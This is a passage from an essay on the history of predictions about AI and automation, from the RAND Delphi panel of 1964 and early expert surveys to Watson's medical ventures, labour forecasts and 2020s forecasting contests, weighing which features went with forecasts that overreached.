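Hinton was probably right about reading scans, but too early. The tools that now read them well are based on the method that excited him in 2016, neural networks that learn from labelled images, whereas later translation systems took almost nothing from Dostert's rules. His advice to stop training radiologists was a worse mistake. More time alone would not have corrected it, because he had misunderstood both the job and the demand for it. Radiologists may still lose their jobs if machines eventually do their other tasks too, but the success of image classifiers in 2016 gave little reason to expect that machines would.

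### Watson after "Jeopardy!"

IBM's Watson also moved into medicine after a public victory. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show "Jeopardy!". Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each against many kinds of evidence, and buzzed in only when its confidence score was high enough. It had learned from thousands of old questions how to weigh the evidence. Jennings wrote in *Slate* that he and Rutter were "the first knowledge-industry workers put out of work" by the new machines, and that he was sure they would not be the last.

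Within days IBM said it expected to have medical products in 18 to 24 months. It met that date, but the products disappointed. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson adviser for cancer doctors and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. Another version, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained it largely on invented patients and their own preferred treatments. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of the system's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

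Very little of Watson's quiz skill carried over to cancer treatment. A "Jeopardy!" clue has one short answer that somebody has usually written down, and a program can find out at once whether it was right. Cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, the result may take years to appear, and the facts about the patient are scattered through notes full of abbreviations. Watson's builders had learned from data for the quiz, but for cancer treatment they had to go back to asking specialists.

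### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most quoted labour forecast of the period covered the whole economy. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. With a group of colleagues, they first judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, given the technology of the time and enough data. They then trained a program to predict those judgments from how much each occupation required dexterity, originality and social skills, and applied it to 702 occupations.

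Many newspapers reported this as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines would be technically capable of, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate. They also left out any new jobs. The growth in American employment from about 144 million in 2013 to more than 160 million in 2025 therefore refutes the prediction the newspapers reported, but not Frey and Osborne's estimate.

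A better objection is that Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did and put only 9% of American jobs above the same 70% threshold. Many people in occupations rated high-risk, such as bookkeeping, also spent time dealing with customers or colleagues. Both estimates started from the same 70 judgments, so any mistake in those judgments about what machines would learn to do would affect both. Frey and Osborne gave physicians and surgeons, a group that included radiologists, a probability of less than 1%.

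## How typical the famous predictions were

Frey and Osborne started from the judgments of a small group of colleagues. Most of the other well-known forecasts since 1946 were one person's opinion, and other experts may have disagreed with them. A few surveys and collections of forecasts show what people who were quoted less often expected.

### The RAND panel of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi survey, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. They hoped to collect considered opinions without a famous or persuasive colleague swaying everyone else. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked or consulted for RAND, where Newell and Shaw had written the Logic Theorist.

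Gordon and Helmer formed six panels, one of them on automation, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. The panelists first proposed developments that might happen within 50 years, then estimated how likely each was in successive periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each panelist gave a development an even chance of happening. They took the median of those years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half. In the later rounds, they summarized the panel's opinions for its members, asked dissenters for their reasons and shared those reasons with the panel.

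The paper plots the automation panel's medians in order on a chart and gives only some of the exact years in its text. For the other medians, the table below shows a range between the exact years given for an earlier and a later development in that order.

| Development | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016, with neural translation |
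| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Not by 1979, when clerical employment was still growing |
| Widespread automatic decisions at management level in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Partly. Software later set air fares and reordered stock, but people still make the plans |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Partly. Computers read many heart tracings by the late 1980s, but general tools took decades longer |
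| Widespread robot services, including housework and refuse collection | 1979–1990 | Not by 2026, apart from simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | ChatGPT scored 155 on the verbal part of a standard test in 2023 |

The panel on scientific breakthroughs also considered machine translation, and predicted it would arrive between 1971 and 1975. So two groups of experts expected working systems within about 15 years. Two years after these forecasts, the ALPAC committee found no immediate prospect of such systems.

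The office forecast is the only labour forecast in the table, and it was very bold. A quarter of the American workforce in 1964 was about 18 million people, but only 10.7 million had clerical jobs, so machines would have had to displace every clerk and several million service workers. Some panelists may have taken "current work force" to mean only office and service workers, but even then the forecast failed. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for changes that could only happen gradually.

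A few panelists foresaw some of the difficulties. One minority opinion on the medical item was that some symptoms are hard to quantify, and that bacteria and viruses adapt, so somebody would have to keep revising the basis of an automated diagnosis. MYCIN's builders later met both problems in some form.

In the first version of the IQ item, Gordon and Helmer asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. The clearer wording probably helped the panelists agree, but they were now forecasting only a test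 score.

Panelists also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each development would have happened. It was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave even odds. At that ratio, a panelist who gave even odds of the IQ machine by 1990 would have been 90% confident of it by about 2011. It took more than a decade longer, so the panel was overconfident as well as too early.

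Almost all the automation panelists thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought measures such as retraining would prevent the worst. Gordon and Helmer went further in their own comments, writing that the new economy might need "only the very ablest people" to manage it and that services might need protection from automation. The panel had rated a law protecting household and service jobs as undesirable, improbable and nearly useless.

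The experts also predicted many developments outside computing too early. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the six panels' forecasts includes a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and a landing on Mars by 2000, and the median date for controlled fusion power was 1986. An explanation that applies only to AI therefore leaves much of the period's optimism unexplained. The population panel, however, underestimated growth. It expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 8 billion in 2100, a figure the world reached in 2022.

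In a short article for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, which is fair only if the predicted dates are ignored.

In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) doubted that such surveys measure expert opinion at all. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he argued that the agreement they produced came from group suggestion, and that experts' answers were in many cases no different from laymen's. He conceded that he had not proved most of the results invalid. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question to their automation panel, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank by 27%. If Sackman was right, some of this narrowing was conformity, and the panelists' real opinions were further apart than the final figures suggest.

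### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Donald Michie, who had taken half of David Levy's chess bet, reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the total is 101% because of rounding).

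The first group was wrong, since nobody had built such a system by 1992. The second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT could do some things better than most adults, but it could not do most of an adult's work, so on any ordinary reading the second group was also too early. The 42%, who were the largest group, have not been proved wrong. If the second group's answers were spread evenly over its 30 years, the median respondent expected human-level machines in about 2014.

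Simon's 1960 forecast of twenty years and Minsky's 1967 forecast of "within a generation" were therefore at the optimistic end of expert opinion, but not outliers. More than a quarter of these specialists still expected human-level machines within 20 years, although the deadline for Simon's four predictions had passed in 1967.

The survey may not be a good guide to what specialists thought in 1958, when they had seen fewer disappointments and could easily have been more optimistic. Muehlhauser found no earlier survey like it, and no later one until 2005. He points out that most early AI publications don't estimate how fast the field would progress. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution.

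Some cautious estimates from that period survive. In his 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, J. C. R. Licklider reported that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military value before 1980. He reckoned that this left about 15 years for people to benefit from working closely with computers, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500." Few people quote this estimate, perhaps because such a wide range is hard to prove wrong.

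A second survey of specialists followed soon after Michie's. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described a set of hypothetical AI products and used a Delphi survey to ask experts in the field when each would exist as a prototype and when as a commercial version. This improved on the RAND questions, because the two dates can be far apart. MYCIN, for example, never got beyond a prototype. Firschein and colleagues did not share the optimism of the 1960s, and wrote that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

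### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme prediction of the period was that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Brad Darrach attributed it to Minsky, who denied making it, in an article about a Stanford robot called Shakey. In Darrach's version, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would be a genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic.

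Minsky wrote a long rebuttal of Darrach's article, according to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted. Bert Raphael, one of the Stanford researchers, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that nobody had shown Darrach the robot working, because the team was changing computers during his visits. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

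Minsky's own account may also be unreliable. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had shared McCarthy's view at the time, that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, after the optimism of the 1960s had become embarrassing. The forecast Minsky published in 1967 was much more definite. He probably did not say "three to eight years", but he may have been more certain about the date than he later remembered.

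McCarthy's views are hard to establish. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that such a machine would take five to 500 years and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He may have changed his mind in between, or Moravec may have exaggerated.

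Serious work can still cite doubtful sources of this kind. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) opens by citing Darrach's article as an example of the claim that AI was imminent.

### Counting published predictions

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to study all the published predictions, not just the memorable ones. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date or range of dates for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each into a single year, using the midpoint for ranges.

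The predicted years were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. But 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. I. J. Good's forecasts fit this pattern unusually well. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years off. In 1962 he chose 1978, 16 years off, and in 1970 he chose about 1994, 24 years off.

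Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how they had built and read a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that the mistake came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. He added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The mistake does not affect the count of 34 out of 95, because that count includes both experts and non-experts.

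They also observed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems, because whether a prediction had failed depended on the date it gave for human-level AI, not on the quality of its reasoning. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction for an earlier date had failed, while one made in 2005 for 2025 could not have failed yet.

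Muehlhauser doubts that such collections can show what experts in general believed. He sorted 65 individual forecasts by source, using a collection assembled by people working with the same institute. About 70% came from three sources. The earliest AI scientists made 5 of the forecasts, and 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had found one another in the 1990s, mostly on mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded the institute, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website it had created. A search among machine-learning researchers instead might have turned up quite different forecasts.

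When a source reported many experts' opinions, Armstrong used only the median, so a survey of 67 computer scientists would count for no more than one journalist's guess. Muehlhauser counted five forecasts by AI scientists from the years before 1971, when optimism was at its height. That is far too few to establish what the field believed, and the surveys are better evidence despite their faults.

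### Forecasts that were too late

In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon warned that prophecies are, "more often than not, far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. For about fifty years this looked wrong for AI. Then some forecasts began to prove too conservative, including a 1997 guess that a computer might need a century to beat people at Go.

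Better evidence comes from contests in which many people forecast the same result. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters how well the best AI model would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected it to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. At the end of that month Google announced Minerva, which solved 50%.

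Steinhardt held another contest for 2023, and the forecasts were too low again. Machine-learning researchers had learned from the first surprise and put more realistic probabilities on fast progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting other subjects, kept underestimating progress.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. The tests were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

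| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on all four, but they too gave each result less than a 50% chance. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

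Across all 38 questions settled so far, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. But trends can also mislead. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, OpenAI's models improved from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, many people therefore expected real progress to take years. In December 2024, the company's o3 model scored 76%.

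These contests probably exaggerate how often people underestimate AI. Organisers choose tests that researchers are already working on, and nobody holds a contest about a skill that machines show no sign of acquiring. People also continued to overestimate AI throughout this period. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but it had none.

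### Which way the errors run

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, including those of RAND's anonymous panelists, were mostly too early, while forecasts of AI test scores in the early 2020s were mostly too late. Experts therefore don't always overestimate the pace of AI progress, and assuming in 2021 that they do would have made a person's forecasts worse.

How many years a forecast covered explains little of this. Simon and Minsky were looking ten to thirty years ahead and the contests covered a few years at most, but Gelernter's prediction about theorems in number theory covered only three years and was also far too early. A change in method is a more likely explanation. Programs in the 1960s improved when somebody thought of a better rule, which nobody could schedule. By the 2020s, companies were improving models by training them with more data and computing power, which they were buying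 in rapidly growing amounts. Forecasters who had learned caution from decades of disappointment were then too cautious. This fits the poor results of the superforecasters, who tend to rely on how often similar things have happened before.

The kind of forecast also matters. Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs was much too early, yet only five years later Steinhardt's forecasters began to underestimate the same general technology. The same person could easily underestimate how well machines will do on tests and overestimate how much they will change employment.

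Predicting later dates would have made forecasts more accurate in 1964 but less accurate in 2021. Allowing for a wider range of outcomes would have helped in both years. When a RAND panel's median date for a development was 12 years away, the middle half of the panel's answers typically ran from 8 to 20 years. The automation panel expected machine translation in 10 to 15 years, but it took about 52.

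## Which features went with forecasts that reached too far

Even a forecaster who allows for a wide range of dates has to judge how much a demonstration proves. People usually explain the failed forecasts by pointing to features that anyone could have noticed at the time, such as tidy rules or a flattering name for the program. The table below shows which of eight such features applied to the machines at the centre of the six cases: ENIAC, the 1954 translation program, the Logic Theorist, Deep Blue, MYCIN and R1, and the image classifiers behind Hinton's forecast. The last two rows give the results of the best-known forecasts, some of which were made long before the machine was built. Simon, for example, predicted a computer chess champion 40 years before Deep Blue.

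| Feature | Arithmetic | Translation | Theorem proving | Chess | Expert systems | Image recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is hard for people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scans yes, photographs no |
| Closed task with complete rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | R1 nearly, MYCIN no | No |
| Small demonstration chosen by the builders | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Knowledge built by hand for one field | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
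| Success is easy to score | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | R1 yes, MYCIN no | Photographs yes, scans less so |
| Human words for what the program does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecaster gains from optimism | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Some |
| Job equated with one task | Sometimes | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| *Same-skill forecast* | Mostly right | About 60 years late | At least 29 years late | 30 years late | Partly right | Partly right, but late |
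| *Wider forecast* | Mass unemployment by 1969: failed | None prominent | All human work by 1980: failed | Key to all thinking, no date: failed | Conversing computers by about 1991: failed | No need for radiologists in 5 to 10 years: failed |

Several entries are judgment calls. Newell, Shaw and Simon took their theorems from an early chapter of *Principia*, where the proofs are short, though they did not pick them to suit their program, the way Garvin had picked his Russian sentences. ENIAC's operators had to prepare every problem by hand, but the machine could do any kind of calculation.

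Forecasts about the skill a machine had already mastered did much better than wider ones. Most of these narrower forecasts eventually came true, often decades late, while none of the wider forecasts with a date came true on time. How far a forecast went beyond what the machine had done therefore seems to matter at least as much as any feature of the machine.

### Why chess is better evidence about people

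People who watched a machine prove a theorem or win at chess often judged it as they would have judged a person. To see why this goes wrong, suppose, using invented numbers, that 60,000 out of 100,000 adults could learn to run a small office. One in 100 of those 60,000 plays strong chess, compared with one in 1,000 of the other 40,000. Then 600 strong players could learn to run the office and 40 could not, so learning that somebody plays strong chess should raise your estimate that they could learn to run the office from 60% to about 94%.

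Statisticians call the ratio between the two rates the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over the other. Here it is 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, or 10. To update a belief, you multiply the odds you started with by this ratio, so odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, become 15 to 1.

Now take 100,000 programs written to play chess, and suppose, very generously for 1997, that 100 of them could also run an office. The programmers were all aiming at chess, so suppose that half of those 100 and half of the rest play it well. Then 50 of the 50,000 strong chess programs could run an office, which is one in a thousand, the same proportion as among all 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 1, so strong chess is no evidence of wider ability.

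Someone who judges the program as if it were a person uses a ratio of 10 instead of 1 and starts from 60% instead of 0.1%. In this example, the starting point causes more of the error. Starting from 0.1%, even a ratio of 10 would give only about a 1% chance that a strong chess program could run the office.

The ratio is 1 because the builders were aiming at chess. Good play by a program that nobody had written or trained for chess would be much better evidence of wider ability. If half of all versatile programs could do this, but only one narrow program in 10,000 could, the ratio would be 5,000. Odds of about one in a thousand would then become about five to one in favour of wider ability. How much a success proves depends on what the builders had to do to get it, and knowing how hard people find the task is a poor substitute for knowing that.

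Tasks that are hard for people can even be easier for machines than tasks people find easy. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at checkers but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, for example, one of its builders had to move the pieces. Moravec argued that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how much is involved. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and he thought people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

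The same illusion misled researchers about which methods were promising. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that perceptrons needed an immense amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while Newell and Simon's programs solved logic problems with comparatively little. Logic seemed harder, so most researchers concluded that Newell and Simon were ahead.

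Moravec's paradox is less useful for predicting what machines will do next. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, or far too hard for both, so the tasks they do discuss would tend to be hard for one and easy for the other even if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. The set of tasks that only people can do has also changed since 1988. Machines can now recognize speech and do much of what vision involves, but they still can't tidy a stranger's kitchen.

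### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus credited the first-step fallacy to Bar-Hillel, who had noticed that translation researchers solved the easy problems first and then thought they were nearly finished. In 1965 Dreyfus argued that work on games and problem solving had followed the same pattern, with early success on simple tasks, or poor work on complicated ones, followed by diminishing returns. He scorned two researchers' definition of progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", because by that definition climbing a tree was progress towards the moon.

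Some first steps do lead to further progress, so Dreyfus had to explain why these would not. He pointed to things that people did and programs did not. A chess player whose comments Simon had recorded first noticed that an opposing rook had no defender, and only then worked through possible moves. Programs could work through moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but he thought that the noticing depended on a vague awareness of the whole board. People could also tell a problem's essential features from its accidental ones, and they could leave a word's meaning open until they needed to settle it.

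Dreyfus used these abilities to predict how far digital computers would get. He thought they could do rote tasks and formal tasks simple enough to calculate, such as tic-tac-toe, but would make only a little progress with chess, Go and difficult proofs. He considered ordinary translation, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns "totally intractable" for them. Those tasks would require a completely different kind of computer, and the brain was the only known example.

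Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods have held up much better than the limits he predicted for machines. Muehlhauser judges the criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Programs built from hand-written rules did stall on translation and most other everyday tasks. Dreyfus also predicted that a chess player who could have a machine calculate possible moves would be a formidable opponent, which remained true until human help no longer improved the programs' play.

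Deep Blue won at chess mostly by counting out possible moves, a method Dreyfus had thought could not take a program very far. He was also wrong when he wrote in 1965 that "the boundary is near", and when he claimed that translation needed a new kind of computer. He quoted with approval Shannon's hope for a machine that would naturally operate in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of a neural network, but neural networks run as programs on digital computers.

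Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running hand-written symbolic rules. If so, much more of what Dreyfus wrote was right. But he also told researchers that they could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines with the computers they had. That was bad advice, even though his criticisms of their programs were good.

### Papert's reply

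Seymour Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus at length and with some venom in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert was a mathematician who ran an AI laboratory with Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Dreyfus taught philosophy. He had arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's chess program, and the program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game, adding only Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that, but he had also used the fact to argue that the boundary was near.

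Papert complained mainly that whenever one program failed at a task, Dreyfus concluded that no program could do it. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A task beyond the "puny machines" of the first decade might be possible on a machine with a million times the capacity.

Dreyfus had classed checkers as computable because, he said, a program could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert replied that no program could. With only five legal moves at each turn, there are about 95 trillion sequences of twenty moves, and a computer that checked a million a second would need three years to choose one move. So checkers differed from chess only in degree, and faster machines or better programs could reduce the difference.

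Dreyfus had also argued that a program for betting on horses could never consider everything that might matter, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod. It would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that any real person would sometimes do worse than another person for the same reason. He thought Dreyfus was asking computers to match an infallible human who did not exist.

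Papert also wrote that judging Greenblatt's program by how well it played would be like judging the Wright brothers' first flight by its twelve seconds in the air. Dostert had compared his 1954 translation program to the same flight, but its method did not lead to further progress. The comparison fits any early success, so it cannot help anyone decide which ones will lead to more.

Papert was right that the failure of one method says little about others, but he did not always follow his own advice. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book proving that single-layer perceptrons could not do certain simple tasks without impractically large numbers of parts. They added an "intuitive judgment" that extending the approach to more layers would be "sterile", although they called checking this an important research problem. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI treated the matter as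 settled, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded neural-network projects remained. Networks with many layers now recognise images, translate and prove theorems.

Papert's explanation for the slow progress of the 1960s was also incomplete. He thought the main obstacles to a mildly intelligent robot were money and a shortage of talented people. He wrote that some ideas might need a hundred man-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone holds today, and Lenat's Cyc project later used much more than a hundred man-years without acquiring common sense. Researchers also needed a method that did not depend on people writing everything down.

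### Names, performance and bodies

Dreyfus was an outsider, but AI researchers made similar criticisms of their own field. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that programmers named parts of their programs after the human abilities they hoped to reproduce, and then assumed the parts had those abilities. For example, a program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott's test, which *Truly Part of You* quotes, was to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 and see whether the programmer still admired the result. He suggested that the General Problem Solver should have been called LFGNS, for "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", a name that would have led fewer people to expect it to solve problems in general.

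The test works well for exposing empty programs, but a foolish name does not make a program fail. "Machine learning" and "neural network" are as wishful as any name McDermott mocked, yet both name methods that worked. McDermott also wrote that people in other fields probably had equally bad faults. If they do, wishful names cannot explain why forecasts about AI in particular went wrong.

Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, gives a more direct explanation. He says that people see how well a machine does one task and assume it has the competence of a person who does that task equally well. If somebody tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether people can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same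 caption but could not answer any of these questions, because they could only label images.

This is the chess inference again with a more everyday example, and it is very hard to fault for the systems Brooks was describing. But his conclusion depends on a fact about the machine that can change. Brooks was still making the argument about language models in January 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), but by then a single model could both caption the photograph and answer all the Frisbee questions. His 2017 remark that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course is also long out of date. His argument is a good reason to test a machine's competence separately, but not to expect the machine to fail.

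In 2021 Mitchell described four errors that she thought made people overconfident about AI. The first is treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The others are assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, being misled by wishful names for what programs do, and believing that intelligence is all in the brain, when human thought also depends on the body, emotions and culture.

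*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, an online reply to her paper from the same year, disputes all four. On the first, it points out that methods for narrow tasks do transfer a little, as when DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, and argues that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was already much more general than a chess program. The reviewer accepts that machines and people find different things hard, but says that modern researchers know this. The reviewer also sees little harm in a researcher's talk of "AlphaGo's goal", because other researchers can translate it into a statement about the mathematics, but newspaper readers usually can't. In 2018, for example, some headlines suggested that computers were overtaking people at reading after programs did well on a test whose answers were always phrases in the passage provided.

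Mitchell's claim about bodies has held up worst, at least for mental work. The reviewer argued that if the body does contribute to thinking, a machine might need 2, 10 or even 100 times more computing power to compensate, which would not matter in the long run. A commenter made a better case for bodies by pointing out that a baby with blocks can run its own experiments and learn what causes what. That may well matter for robots, but language models have learned enough about boxes and playpens without bodies, mostly from text, to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence.

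### Looking for counterexamples

Measuring how often a feature leads to a failed forecast would require a comparison group of many demonstrations, including dull ones, along with the forecasts people made from them before anyone knew the results. Nobody has compiled such a group, and six famous cases cannot replace it.

With so few cases, a feature can also match the failures by luck. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether each of the eight features was present in each of the six cases. Any one feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all of the bad forecasts and none of the good ones, or the reverse. The chance that at least one of the eight would do so is 1 − (31/32)^8, or about 22%. The real risk of a lucky match is greater, because people drew up these lists of features after they knew which forecasts had failed.

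A partial remedy is to look for the same features in forecasts that did better. The perceptron gives a reason to doubt part of the list. In 1958 it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, and *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The next year Rosenblatt, its inventor, called it a machine "capable of having original ideas". The demonstration was tiny, the results were described in human terms, and the forecaster had an interest in the machine's success. The forecasts reached much too far for their time, but the perceptron was an ancestor of the networks that now recognize images and produce speech and text. In 1960 the clearest difference between it and the Logic Theorist was that nobody had written the perceptron's knowledge by hand.

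A small amount of evidence can also support a good forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who worked for a computer chip maker, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. Brooks notes that Moore had only four data points. The growth continued for about fifty years, although the doubling time gradually lengthened to more than two years.

Asking why a trend should continue would have taught a forecaster more than counting its data points. Brooks had five data points showing that the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year held 256. The doubling stopped once people could carry all their music. Chip makers, by contrast, had a physical reason to expect further progress, because a circuit can still detect whether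 a charge is present when the charge is halved.

A forecaster's interests are also a poor guide to whether a forecast reached too far. Moore stood to gain from optimism and was right, while Brooks has been one of the best-known sceptics about robots despite having an interest in optimism about them. RAND's panelists had less to gain from a bold prediction because they answered anonymously, yet their forecasts were far too early. Sceptics have interests too. Papert quoted Dreyfus as writing that intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists and existentialists", whose work Dreyfus drew on.

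Closed tasks and easy scoring also preceded forecasts that were too cautious. The tests in the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022 had definite answers, and most forecasters expected AI to do worse than it did. Exact rules and clear scores help researchers improve a machine, so a forecast of further progress at the same skill is more likely to be right. They are a warning only when someone extends the forecast to work that has neither.

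### Ranking the features

The table ranks the features by how well they separate forecasts that reached too far from those that did better. "Moderate" confidence means that a feature's rank would probably change little with a proper comparison group, and "low" means that a few new cases could easily change it.

| Rank | Feature | Most useful for judging | Awkward example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
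| 1 | Knowledge built by hand for one field | Other-skill forecasts | AlphaZero learned its skill and was still narrow | Moderate |
| 2 | Job equated with one task | Labour forecasts | Human computers did lose their jobs | Moderate |
| 3 | Small demonstration chosen by the builders | Same-skill forecasts | The Wright brothers' first flight | Low |
| 4 | Closed task with complete rules | Other-skill forecasts | Underestimated scores on mathematics tests | Low |
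| 5 | Success is easy to score | Other-skill forecasts | The same tests | Low |
| 6 | Forecaster gains from optimism | Very little | Moore's forecast about chips | Low |
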